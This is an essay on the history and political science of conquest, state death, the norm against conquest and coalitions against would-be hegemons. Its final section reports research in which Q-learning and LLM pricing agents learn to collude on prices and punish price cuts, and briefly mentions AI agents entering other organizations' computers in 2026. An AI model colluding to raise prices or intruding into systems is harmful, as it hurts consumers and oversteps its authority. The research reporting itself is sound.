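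That exception left much to the judgment of an official months away by sea. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered Mysore and took large territories from the Maratha states of central India. The authorities at home replaced him in 1805, when his wars had become too expensive, but kept most of the land. Anderson's list of unauthorized acquisitions includes Maratha lands in 1818, Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1846 and 1849. *British relations with Sind, 1799-1843* (Huttenback, 1962) starts from the paradox that the empire kept growing against the wishes of the authorities at home.

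Parliament had more success limiting the Company's trade, because the monopoly had an expiry date. The *East India Company Act 1793* extended it for twenty years from March 1794, after which Parliament could end it with three years' notice. Parliament did not have to prove an offence, whereas an antitrust prosecutor does. In 1813 it opened trade with India to other British merchants, who had lobbied hard for the change. In 1833 it ended the Company's remaining monopoly, on tea and trade with China, and told the Company to stop trading altogether.

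The Company went on governing India until the rebellion of 1857. The next year Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown.

| Year | What Parliament or ministers did | Years after Plassey | Outcome for the Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Took a yearly payment | 10 | Tolerated |
| 1773 | Lent it money and imposed rules | 16 | Penalized but left in place |
| 1784 | Put ministers over its political decisions | 27 | Penalized but left in place |
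| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India | 56 | Cut back |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | 76 | Cut back |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | 101 | Removed |

Britain itself counts as "victorious" in every row of the table because it kept the conquests and the other European powers accepted them. Most of the acts of Parliament dealt with a problem for people in Britain, such as a bankrupt company, merchants shut out of trade or a rebellion that threatened British rule, and none of the acts returned Bengal to its former rulers.

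The Company's shareholders also did well. When the Company gave up its trade, Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of £10.50 a year on every £100 of stock, paid by Indian taxpayers. Parliament could buy them out after forty years at £200 for every £100 of stock. The Company dissolved in 1874, and Britain kept India until 1947.

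## Conquest by states since 1816

Anderson's list covers only successful conquests by great powers, so we can't use it to estimate how often conquest fails. Other political scientists have counted the states that died and, more recently, the attempts to take territory. They agree that states now rarely conquer other states entirely, but disagree about how much less common smaller conquests have become and whether a rule against conquest is the reason.

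### How often states die

Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of how often states disappear and why. According to anonymous Knowt study notes on the article, she defines state death as the formal loss of independent authority over foreign policy to another state. This can happen through conquest or long occupation, but also when a state joins a union or breaks up. Her list of states includes only those with at least 500,000 people that had diplomatic recognition or belonged to the League of Nations or the United Nations. A conquered state that regains its independence is treated as a new case, so its earlier death still counts.

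According to the notes, 50 of the article's 202 states had died since 1816, 35 of them violently. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death* (2007). This share is higher partly because most of the 202 states joined the list after 1816, many of them after 1945, when conquest had become much less of a danger.

The count leaves out many conquests. A state that loses a province still counts as surviving, and most of the African and Asian kingdoms that European empires conquered never had the diplomatic recognition needed to be included.

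Fazal's main finding is that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, die more often than others. Their yearly risk of violent death is estimated at about 2.4 times that of other states. Each rival may prefer to leave the buffer alone, but neither can trust the other to do so. Suppose a state would lose 4 units if its rival took the buffer, but only 1 unit on balance if it conquered the buffer first, because the losses from war exceed the value of the land. If the rival will attack with probability q, the average loss from waiting is 4q, so conquest is the better choice whenever q is above one quarter, even though both rivals would be better off if neither attacked. Each can see that the other faces the same choice, which makes both more suspicious. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795 partly for this reason, and neither reforms nor alliances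 saved it.

More surprisingly, Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Her results give little support to the common theory in international relations that states must arm and find allies or perish, so that the system gradually removes those that neglect power. Lemke's *How States Die*, which uses a much broader definition of a state, similarly found that strength was unrelated to state death and that states that won conflicts did not last longer. Fazal's data include only 35 violent state deaths, so her statistics could miss a moderate effect. Still, a weak country in a quiet region seems to have been safer than a stronger one between two rival states.

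Violent state death nearly stopped after 1945. The yearly risk fell by about 94%, according to the study notes. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is probably an exception. *What's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's observation that voluntary unions and break-ups, such as those of Germany and Czechoslovakia, now far outnumber violent deaths.

### The argument that outlawing war worked

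In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy, for the decline in conquest. They argue that the pact changed what a victor could legally keep, although many historians regard it as a failure because the Second World War began eleven years later.

Before the pact, a state that won territory in war generally gained a legal right to it. *Your Book Review* (2022), a summary of the book, describes how the United States justified its 1846 war against Mexico largely by citing unpaid debts. An arbitration panel had awarded American claimants about $2 million, which Mexico could not pay. The United States ended up with much of Mexico's land. Under the old law, a neutral country also had to treat both sides alike, so economic sanctions against an aggressor would have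 given the aggressor a legal reason for war. After 1928, lawyers argued that a state that broke the pact wronged every other signatory, so any of them could cut off trade with it.

Hathaway and Shapiro estimate that the average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33% between 1816 and 1928 to 0.17% after 1948. For a single state, that is a change from about one conquest every 75 years to about one every 590 years.

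They also found that other states refused to recognize many of the conquests made between 1929 and 1949, and that nearly all of that land returned to its former owners. But the armies that defeated Germany, Italy and Japan returned most of it, and the law can't be credited with their victory. It may have affected what the victors did next, since the United States and Britain took little territory for themselves. But the Soviet Union kept eastern Poland and the three Baltic states, and the Baltic states recovered their independence only in 1991.

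An earlier article by Mark Zacher, *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), made the best-known case that states had come to accept a rule against changing borders by force. His figures and several later ones appear in a survey of the data by O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial conflicts in which land changed hands | 67–90% (half-centuries before 1951) | 27% (1951–2000) | Zacher |
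| The same, with consistent criteria | | 59% | Dan Altman |
| Peace accords that restored the old borders after one side had captured land | Under 5% (before 1919) | Over 90% (after 1970) | Brown |
| Wars that ended in a peace treaty | Over 70% (before 1950) | 15% (after 1950) | Fazal |
| Attempted conquests aimed at unpopulated land | 28% (before 1980) | 60% (after 1980) | Altman |
| Attempted conquests aimed at undefended land | 31% (before 1980) | 60% (after 1980) | Altman |

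The best evidence for the norm is that, since 1970, victors have nearly always returned captured territory when the fighting ended in a peace accord. If only the loss of lives and money in war restrained states, victors would usually keep territory they had already captured, as Britain did with Sind. However, few recent wars end in a formal treaty, and a conqueror can hold territory for decades after a ceasefire.

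### Altman's count of attempts

The estimates in the second row of the table depend heavily on definitions. Zacher's figures suggest that only about a quarter of territorial conflicts after 1950 transferred any land. The political scientist Dan Altman applied the same criteria to every period and found that the share was 59%. This is a rough success rate for fighting over territory, but it doesn't show which side gained land or whether that side kept it.

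Altman argues in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that conquest has changed more than it has declined. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, states have more often used a fait accompli, in which they quickly seize a small area and hope the victim will accept the loss without going to war. Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but small seizures continued.

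His earlier article, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 seizures of this kind between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory. His book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about five every three years (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Dividing 112 by 175 would not give a success rate, because the two counts cover different years and the 175 attempts include failures and methods other than the fait accompli.

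The number of independent states has roughly tripled since 1918, so even if the number of seizures a year had stayed the same, the average state would be about a third as likely to suffer one as in 1918. Active territorial claims per state have also dropped sharply over the past century. Altman's findings are therefore compatible with an improvement in security, though a smaller one than Zacher described.

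What needs explaining is why states stopped taking provinces but went on taking islands and border posts. Becker's approach to crime suggests an answer. Suppose that an island is worth 1 unit to a state and that a war over it would cost 20. If p is the chance that the victim fights, seizing the island pays when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 20,

which means that p must be below about 5%. A province worth 10 units would be worth the gamble at any p up to a third, but its owner will almost certainly fight for it. Threats of war can therefore deter the large seizure and fail to deter the small one. In Altman's data, attempts have indeed shifted towards land with few people and no garrison, where p is lowest.

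Small gambles can still lead to large wars. If a state makes ten seizures, each with a 3% chance of war, the chance of at least one war is 26%. Altman finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its rulers expected Britain to accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands after ten weeks. China was luckier when it took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, and it still holds them.

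Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that neither the land's material value nor ethnic ties explain most attempts to seize disputed territory since 1945. They suspect that officers often seize territory to advance their careers, which fits the unauthorized conquests Anderson describes. If so, making conquest less profitable for the country would not stop these attempts, since the officers would still benefit.

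Altman concludes that the constraint on aggression likely to cause war is much stronger than the constraint on changing borders. To explain the same facts, O'Mahoney argues instead that war has lost its legitimacy as a way to settle disputes, so states look for actions they can defend in other terms. They hold referendums in occupied land, call invasions self-defence or special operations, and prefer small seizures because these are easier to present as something other than war. By Fazal's count, no state has formally declared war since 1972, although wars have continued.

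The two accounts are hard to tell apart for small seizures, which are less likely to cause war and also easier to excuse. O'Mahoney's account better explains why other states keep objecting after the fighting ends. He found 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which states considered refusing to recognize the results of force, and ten in which they persistently refused. Only Turkey recognizes Northern Cyprus, which it occupied in 1974, and the territory cannot trade directly with the European Union. Zacher counted the invasion as evidence against the norm, while O'Mahoney cites the reaction as evidence for it. On the outcome scale, Turkey has been penalized but left in place for half a century.

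### Whom restraint protected

Altman questions how much conquest declined after 1945. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) suggests that states already showed some restraint before then. European states took no territory from one another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although they fought 18 wars within Europe. In the previous century, 14% of wars between European powers had involved competition for colonies.

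European empires sometimes came close to war before settling a border by negotiation. This happened in 1885, when Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on the approaches to British India, and in 1898, when French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan. Goettlich attributes these settlements partly to a belief that Europeans shared a mission to civilize the rest of the world, and partly to trade, which often gave them influence without annexation. Small European populations in the colonies also feared that a war among Europeans would encourage revolts.

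This restraint among states did not protect the people their empires ruled. The same governments that respected each other's colonial borders conquered most of Africa. The restraint also had limits outside the circle of European powers. The United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898, and Britain conquered two white settler republics in South Africa soon afterwards.

In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke tests who benefited from the later norm by including "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without foreign recognition. Examples are present-day Somaliland and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its country. He covers only the developing world, and finds that state death became less likely there after 1945 for these contenders but not for recognized states. We would expect the reverse, because the norm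 is supposed to protect recognized states.

One possible reason is that much of the earlier danger to recognized states was in Europe. The unifications of Italy and Germany eliminated many small states in the nineteenth century, and Hitler's conquests eliminated more. Leaving Europe out removes many of the deaths that make the later period look safer. Lemke also counts a state as dead when a territorial contender replaces its government, as the political scientist Gleditsch notes in a review of the book. A rule against foreign conquest would do little to prevent a rebel victory, so the result doesn't refute the norm, but it does suggest that the worldwide decline in state death owes a lot to the end of conquest in Europe.

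### Norms, nuclear weapons, American power and profit

The norm is one of several possible explanations for the decline, and most of the others date from about 1945. In that year, the United Nations Charter banned the use of force against any state's territory, and the United States tested the first nuclear weapon and emerged as the strongest power. Simply comparing the periods before and after 1945 cannot separate the effects of these changes.

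Nuclear weapons probably explain part of the peace among the great powers, which now risk destruction if they try to conquer each other. They explain less about the safety of states that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them in their defense. They also don't prevent small seizures. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a territory of nuclear-armed Britain, in 1982, and Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal can also help a conqueror by discouraging other states from helping the victim.

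Fazal gives much of the credit to the United States, which promoted the norm and sometimes enforced it. She expects violent state death to return if American power or preferences change. This explanation fits the uneven treatment of conquerors. Indonesia, an American partner in the Cold War, invaded East Timor in December 1975 and held it until 1999, although the Security Council had called on it to withdraw. The United States recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. But American enforcement can't explain why victors with no American troops nearby also tend to return captured land.

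The remaining explanation is that conquest no longer pays. Rich countries earn more from skilled work and trade than from land or raw materials, and an occupation requires many soldiers, who have become expensive. This would explain why rich countries lost interest in colonies, but it is less persuasive for poorer countries, or for oil fields that a small garrison can hold. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial economy, as Germany did in western Europe during the Second World War.

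These causes probably worked together by affecting different decisions. Fear of war and falling profits can explain why governments attempt fewer large conquests. The norm better explains what happens after an attempt, such as sanctions against the conqueror or a victor's decision to withdraw. Whether anyone fights to reverse a conquest depends largely on American power, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

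### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and controlled it within about two days. Iraq had large debts from its war with Iran, some owed to Kuwait, and it accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had some reason to expect that he would go unpunished, because a week earlier the American ambassador had told him that her government took no position on border disputes between Arab states.

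The Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion and imposed a trade embargo four days later. When Iraq annexed Kuwait, the council declared the annexation void, but Iraq did not withdraw. In November the council authorized force, and an American-led coalition of more than 30 countries began bombing in January 1991. Its ground attack in late February drove the Iraqi army out in 100 hours.

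Iraq had occupied Kuwait for nearly seven months. By Fazal's definition, this was a violent state death that was later reversed. Iraq had to accept weapons inspections and remained under sanctions until 2003. It also paid $52.4 billion in compensation, mostly from oil revenue, finishing in 2022. Iraq rates as "cut back" in 1991 because it gave up Kuwait and bore these further penalties. Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years.

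Other states have rarely reversed a conquest as quickly as they reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, but they had failed to deter it. Their success also depended on unusual conditions. Kuwait's oil mattered to the world economy, and Saudi Arabia, which feared it might be next, provided bases. The Soviet Union, Iraq's former patron, voted for the use of force, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Indonesia occupied East Timor, which had none of Kuwait's advantages, for 24 years, and perhaps 100,000 or more East Timorese died during the occupation.

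### Crimea and Ukraine since 2014

Apart from its size, Russia's seizure of Crimea in February 2014 was a typical fait accompli. Soldiers without insignia took over, Ukraine's forces did not fight back, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March after a referendum under occupation. The United Nations General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to reject the change in Crimea's status. Western governments imposed limited sanctions, and Germany later approved a new gas pipeline from Russia. By 2021 the outcome lay between "tolerated" and "penalized but left in place".

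The light penalty may have made the next attempt more likely. In February 2022, Russia sent troops towards Kyiv, apparently to take control of the whole country. Altman's data suggest that such attempts had become very rare. The response was far stronger this time. Ukraine fought, and Western countries armed it and froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Finland and Sweden, which had long stayed out of military alliances, joined NATO. When Russia announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian provinces in September 2022, 143 states voted to condemn it and only five, including Russia, voted against.

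In 2022 The Economist called Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine an exception to the decline of conquest and predicted that it would probably fail. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv failed within weeks, and it later lost much of the other land it had taken. But it still held about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025, compared with about 7% before the invasion. Britain's defence ministry estimated in June 2025 that about a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded in the war. During 2025, Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. At that pace, taking the rest would need about a century.

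The United States, the norm's main sponsor, has also changed its attitude. In February 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution that supported Ukraine's territorial integrity and called on Russia to withdraw. A draft American peace plan that November would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice and required Ukraine to leave the parts of Donetsk it still held. President Trump had also threatened to take over Greenland and the Panama Canal. Fazal warned in 2007 about such changes in American preferences.

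At the end of 2025, Russia was penalized but left in place. A ceasefire on the existing front line, without recognition of the annexations, would keep it in that category and leave Ukraine with a conflict like the one in Cyprus, but much larger. If the major powers recognized the annexations, Russia would be victorious in the annexed territory. Goettlich doubts that even this would bring back unrestricted conquest, because earlier rules survived with exceptions. He expects states to change how they apply the rule against conquest, as nineteenth-century empires did when they respected each other's borders and ignored everyone else's.

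### The conquerors that are still here

A list of dead states gives little information about who took their land. In an invented example, ten states start with equal territory, and one conquers four others and ends up with half of all the land. The other five survivors never conquered anybody, so an observer who looks only at which states survived may conclude that conquest is a poor way to survive.

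Most of the largest countries grew partly by conquest and still hold most of the land they took. After defeating Mexico in 1848, the United States took about 1.4 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of Ukraine, and paid $15 million for it. Russia conquered Siberia, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and lost only some of this land when the Soviet Union broke up. China's present borders result largely from the Qing dynasty's conquests in the eighteenth century. Germany and Italy exist because Prussia and Piedmont absorbed their neighbours.

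This doesn't contradict Lemke's finding that victories aren't associated with longer survival, because a few successful conquerors can hold a large share of the world's territory even if the typical conqueror gains nothing. Other conquerors failed, and the coalitions that defeated Napoleon and Hitler reversed larger conquests than Iraq's. But the norm of territorial integrity took hold only after many of the most successful conquests were complete. It has since protected those gains along with all other borders. By the middle of the twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union, two of the largest beneficiaries of earlier conquests, were permanent members of the Security Council and could veto enforcement of the norm.

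## Coalitions against states that sought to dominate the rest

Long before states professed a rule against conquest, political writers believed that states would balance against any state that grew strong enough to threaten the rest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave this idea its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He expected balancing to restore an even distribution of power whenever something upset it, as long as the states wanted to survive and had no common ruler.

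His argument also involves selection, much like Alchian's argument about firms. States that deal well with threats do better, others copy them, and those that do neither fall behind or disappear. States should therefore end up balancing even if few leaders understand why. But this process favors strong states whatever they use their strength for, so it preserves a balance only while several of them survive, and it can end the balance if one grows strong enough to conquer the others.

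Robert Gilpin, another political scientist, emphasized the cost of expansion more. Armies lose strength as they move away from home, and a conqueror has to govern people who may resist. Beyond some point, another province costs more than it brings in, and a state that keeps expanding ruins itself.

### Seven systems outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for these theories came from Europe since about 1500, where no state subdued all the others. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines cases from elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents them at greater length, in eight studies of seven systems.

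They call a system balanced if power is divided among two or more leading states, and hegemonic if one state dominates most of it. The dominant state doesn't have to rule everyone, since then even the Roman Empire wouldn't count. Only moves against a potential ruler of the whole system count as balancing. A state that joins that power to defeat a local enemy is bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger party.

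The table lists the seven systems and rates each leading state on the outcome scale.

| System | Leading state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | Victorious by about 700 BCE, removed by 609 BCE |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | Persia | Cut back (479 BCE) |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BCE | Rome | Victorious (146 BCE) |
| India, 600–232 BCE | Magadha, later under the Maurya dynasty | Victorious by about 250 BCE |
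| China, 656–221 BCE | Qin | Victorious (221 BCE) |
| Mesoamerica, from about 1400 | The Aztecs | Victorious in much of central Mexico by 1500, removed in 1521 |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Victorious until the nineteenth century, as a leader whom Korea and Vietnam mostly accepted |

Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases repeatedly ended in hegemony, with no general tendency towards balance. Only Persia clearly failed to dominate the other states in its system.

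This result depends partly on where a system's borders are drawn. Rome dominated the Mediterranean but had a strong neighbour to the east in the Parthian Empire, so a wider map would show two great powers instead of one. The cases may also overrepresent successful conquerors, because empires leave archives and monuments, while ten small kingdoms that held one another in check for centuries may leave little to study. Even so, the cases refute the claim that balance is the normal condition everywhere.

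### Why coalitions come late or not at all

The most common difficulty is that each state would rather let others do the fighting. Suppose a conqueror threatens six states, each of which would lose 100 units if the conqueror won. A state that joins a coalition loses 20 units by fighting and lowers the conqueror's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. This reduces its expected loss from conquest by only 15 units, so no state joins. Yet if all six joined, the conqueror's chance would fall by 90 points, and each state's expected loss from conquest would fall by 90 units. A state strong enough to lower the chance by 25 points on its own would join whatever the others did, which is why coalitions often depend on one large member.

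Some states go further and help the conqueror. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Schweller asks whether states more often side with the weaker or the stronger side in a conflict, and names profit as one motive for choosing the stronger. In the 730s BCE, King Ahaz of Judah paid Assyria for help against two neighbours, Israel and Damascus. Assyria destroyed both kingdoms within about twelve years, and Judah became its vassal.

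States also struggle to tell in advance which rival is the greater danger. A state may reasonably ally with a stronger but distant power against a weaker one next door, and find that it has helped the greater threat. Around 200 BCE, several Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon and within about fifty years dominated Greece too. Similarly, the Aztecs' enemies supplied most of the troops with which Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, and then came under Spanish rule themselves.

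Waltz expected threatened states to copy a successful rival's methods, but reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt someone powerful inside it. Nobles who command their own troops, for instance, have good reason to resist a national army. Kaufman and colleagues therefore expect states to reform more slowly than the threats they face require.

How long a coalition has to stop a conqueror depends on how much of each conquest the conqueror can use. Suppose there are seven states, each with a strength of 1. If one of them can use everything it takes, it has a strength of 4 after three conquests, and the remaining three can't match it even if they all unite. If resistance and garrisons leave it only a quarter of what it takes, it has a strength of 1.75 after three conquests, against 3 for the others, and it needs five conquests to become stronger than all the rest together. An empire's ability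 to tax and recruit in its new provinces therefore matters as much as its ability to fight.

### Land powers and sea powers

Europe fits the theory better, but only for threats from land powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares alliances in Europe over five centuries with those in the worldwide system of trade and naval power. Coalitions against a dominant power were frequent in Europe but much less so at sea. When one state's share of naval power rose, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

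They attribute the difference to what each kind of power wants. A state with a huge army can march into its neighbours' capitals, while a state with a huge navy mostly wants access to markets. The leading sea power did sometimes face a coalition. France, Spain and the Netherlands joined the war against Britain between 1778 and 1780, when it was fighting to keep its American colonies. But no such alliance ended British naval supremacy, which Britain used to build an empire overseas. A state could therefore become extremely powerful without uniting the others against it, provided it did not threaten to occupy them.

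Even against land powers, coalitions formed late. In an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. A state could thus become the strongest on the continent, and remain so for some time, before a coalition was likely to form against it.

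### How Qin conquered its rivals

In 656 BCE, what is now China contained many independent states that fought wars, exchanged envoys and made alliances. Over the next three centuries, Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried and failed to dominate the others, but by 221 BCE the western state of Qin had conquered every remaining state. A scholar writing about 120 years earlier, in 340 BCE, would have had as much support for Waltz's theory as Waltz found in Europe.

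Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, argues that theorists study what stops conquerors but neglect how conquerors respond. Qin was one of the weaker great powers until it began reforms in 356 BCE. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for merit and set up an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to all registered men and taxed most of what they produced beyond their needs. It also conscripted them, rewarding victory with land and honours and punishing desertion with torture or death. Other states had tried some of these reforms, but Qin took them further.

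Qin then became far more aggressive. It started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before 356 BCE and 51 of the 95 after that. Weaker states discussed an alliance against it but kept attacking one another for land, and 27 of those 95 wars were among Qin's six main rivals. Only eight coalitions responded to Qin's 51 attacks. Five of them lost or broke up, and three defeated Qin without stopping its rise. An attack by Qin thus had about a 6% chance of ending in defeat by a coalition. By Becker's reasoning, Qin's losses from such a defeat would have had to be 17 times what it stood to gain to deter it.

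Qin worked hard to keep its rivals divided. In 312 BCE it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time. It offered Chu's king 600 li of land (a li is roughly half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. The king broke the alliance, but Qin gave him only six li. Enraged, he attacked Qin without allies and lost 600 li of his own land. In 260 and 247 BCE, Qin bribed officials in rival courts to have able generals dismissed. The general dismissed in 247 BCE had just led a coalition to victory over Qin, and no later coalition had any real success.

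The other states also misjudged which state was most dangerous. For decades Qi looked more threatening than Qin, and Qin encouraged an alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BCE. Qin stood out as the main threat only after that, when most of its rivals were too weak to catch up. Qin kept them weak by killing captured soldiers in large numbers.

Gilpin predicted that distance would make each further conquest harder. Qin avoided much of this difficulty by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It turned conquered territory into districts under its own officials, who could tax and conscript the inhabitants. By 257 BCE it held about half the land in the system, and the other six states together could probably no longer match it. Qin conquered them one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE.

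Gilpin's mechanism took effect after Qin's conquests. The First Emperor kept expanding in several directions, and forced labour, taxes and military service drove his subjects to revolt. The dynasty fell in 206 BCE, but the states it had conquered did not return permanently, because the next dynasty, the Han, rebuilt the empire on Qin's administration.

### Why Napoleon failed

Napoleonic France resembled Qin in several ways. The Revolution had given it conscription, a national tax system and promotion by merit, and Napoleon was skilled at isolating his enemies. By 1810 he controlled most of western and central Europe. Seven coalitions fought France between 1792 and 1815, and the first five lost.

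Hui attributes the different ending mainly to Europe's weaker states. For centuries, European kings had hired mercenaries, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices, because these methods raised armies faster than reform did. But the methods also left governments poor at collecting taxes and holding conquered land. France had about 25 million people, more than all the warring Chinese states combined. Yet when Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with 600,000 men, allies supplied about half of the troops and other resources. Qin had raised an army of the same size from its own population.

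Because Napoleon needed allies, he could not treat defeated states as Qin did. Prussia and Austria kept their governments and armies, and both turned against him in 1813, after he had lost most of his army in Russia. His reforms, unlike Qin's, were unfamiliar to his rivals and alarmed them all at once. Britain, which could borrow cheaply, paid other states to fight him. The sixth coalition drove him from power in 1814, and the seventh defeated him when he returned the next year.

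Scholars dispute how much credit the coalitions deserve for Napoleon's defeat. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, claim that states did not balance against Napoleon as they later did against the Soviet Union. John Vasquez argues that Napoleon lost because he overexpanded. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so overexpansion alone explains little. The two explanations are compatible, since the disaster in Russia gave Austria and Prussia a chance to change sides, and without it they might have remained Napoleon's allies.

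Geography offers a simpler explanation than Hui's for the difference between China and Europe. Mountains and seas divide western Europe, which should make it harder to conquer. *Comparative analysis of the international systems of Ancient China and Modern Europe* (Vidal Pérez, 2024) also explains the contrast in geopolitical terms. Hui answers that mountain ranges and great rivers divided the Chinese states too. This is a good reply about land barriers, but it doesn't address the English Channel. The Channel kept Napoleon from reaching Britain, which financed new coalitions after he beat Austria and Prussia, while none of Qin's rivals had a comparable refuge.

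Hui lists at least six disadvantages that France had and Qin did not. Two cases are too few to show which of these disadvantages decided the outcome, or whether Napoleon would have won if he had stayed out of Russia.

### The coalition against Hitler

Adolf Hitler's defeat in 1945 is the most famous success of a coalition, but most of its members did not join to restore a balance of power. Britain and France let Germany take Austria and part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and went to war only after the invasion of Poland in September 1939. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler that August and took eastern Poland as its share. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined the German side in 1940 and 1941.

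Of the three powers that did most to defeat Germany, only Britain entered the war by its own decision. By the summer of 1940 France had fallen, and Britain was the only great power still fighting Germany. The Soviet Union entered because Germany invaded it in June 1941. The United States was already sending Britain weapons, but it did not fully enter the war until that December, when Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it.

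The outcome therefore depended a good deal on Hitler's choices and on the size of the states he attacked. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that Europe escaped domination because new powers, notably Russia and the United States, kept entering from its edges. A closed system, like China's after 284 BCE, had no such outside powers to draw on. The German regime counts as removed in 1945, but by then the war had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens alone.

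### What remains of the theory

This evidence contradicts Waltz's strong claim that systems of states tend to return to a balance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post about a review essay in the journal World Politics, reaches the same conclusion but says a weaker version may be defensible. In that version, states feel pressure to resist a dominant power but may act too late or fail. The post adds that rival theories also include this claim, so the weaker version may no longer be a distinct theory.

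Levy and Thompson's results suggest that coalitions form mainly against a land power that is already close to dominance. Hui's comparison suggests that they succeed when the conqueror cannot make full use of what it conquers, and the European wars suggest that it helps if the conqueror cannot reach at least one strong opponent. These conditions fit the known cases, but scholars derived them from those same cases, so they still need to be tested on others.

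Few other cases exist. Europe saw perhaps five serious bids for domination between 1500 and 1945, by the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany twice, and all five failed. These bids were not independent of each other, because they shared the same geography and Britain (or England before it) opposed every one. Counting Europe as a single system and adding it to the seven in the table gives eight. A leading state came to dominate six of them, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97% if they were a random sample. The true uncertainty is larger, because the systems were not randomly drawn and Mesoamerica is a doubtful case. Conquest has also declined since 1945, so there are hardly any new attempts to study.

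## How AI agents behave under competition and fraud rules

People ran every organization in the record so far, but software now makes some of the decisions that antitrust and fraud law govern, such as what to charge and what to tell a supplier. Researchers have watched this software compete in simulated markets, and in 2026 regulators had to respond when AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) entered other organizations' computers.

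### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every price the program could charge in each situation. A program mostly picks the price with the best score, occasionally tries another at random, and updates the scores from the profits it makes. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price. If one of them cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

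Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) reused this market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and their figures show why punishment keeps prices high. Two sellers who each cared only about the current round would charge the competitive price, 1.47 in the paper's units, and earn 22.29 each per round. A monopolist owning both businesses would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one drops to about 1.66, it earns roughly 41 in that round, a gain of about 7. But if the other retaliates and both charge 1.47 in the next round, the seller that cut its price earns about 11 less than it did when both charged 1.92, which more than cancels the gain.

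Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them, so many economists doubted that real firms would use them to set prices.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, as pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for abrupt changes in pricing habits to identify stations that probably used it. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method works reasonably well.

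Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. An ambitious manager might buy it and also raise profits in other ways. So Assad and colleagues relied on adoption by a brand's headquarters, which a single station doesn't control. This solves the problem only if headquarters changed nothing else at its stations at the same time.

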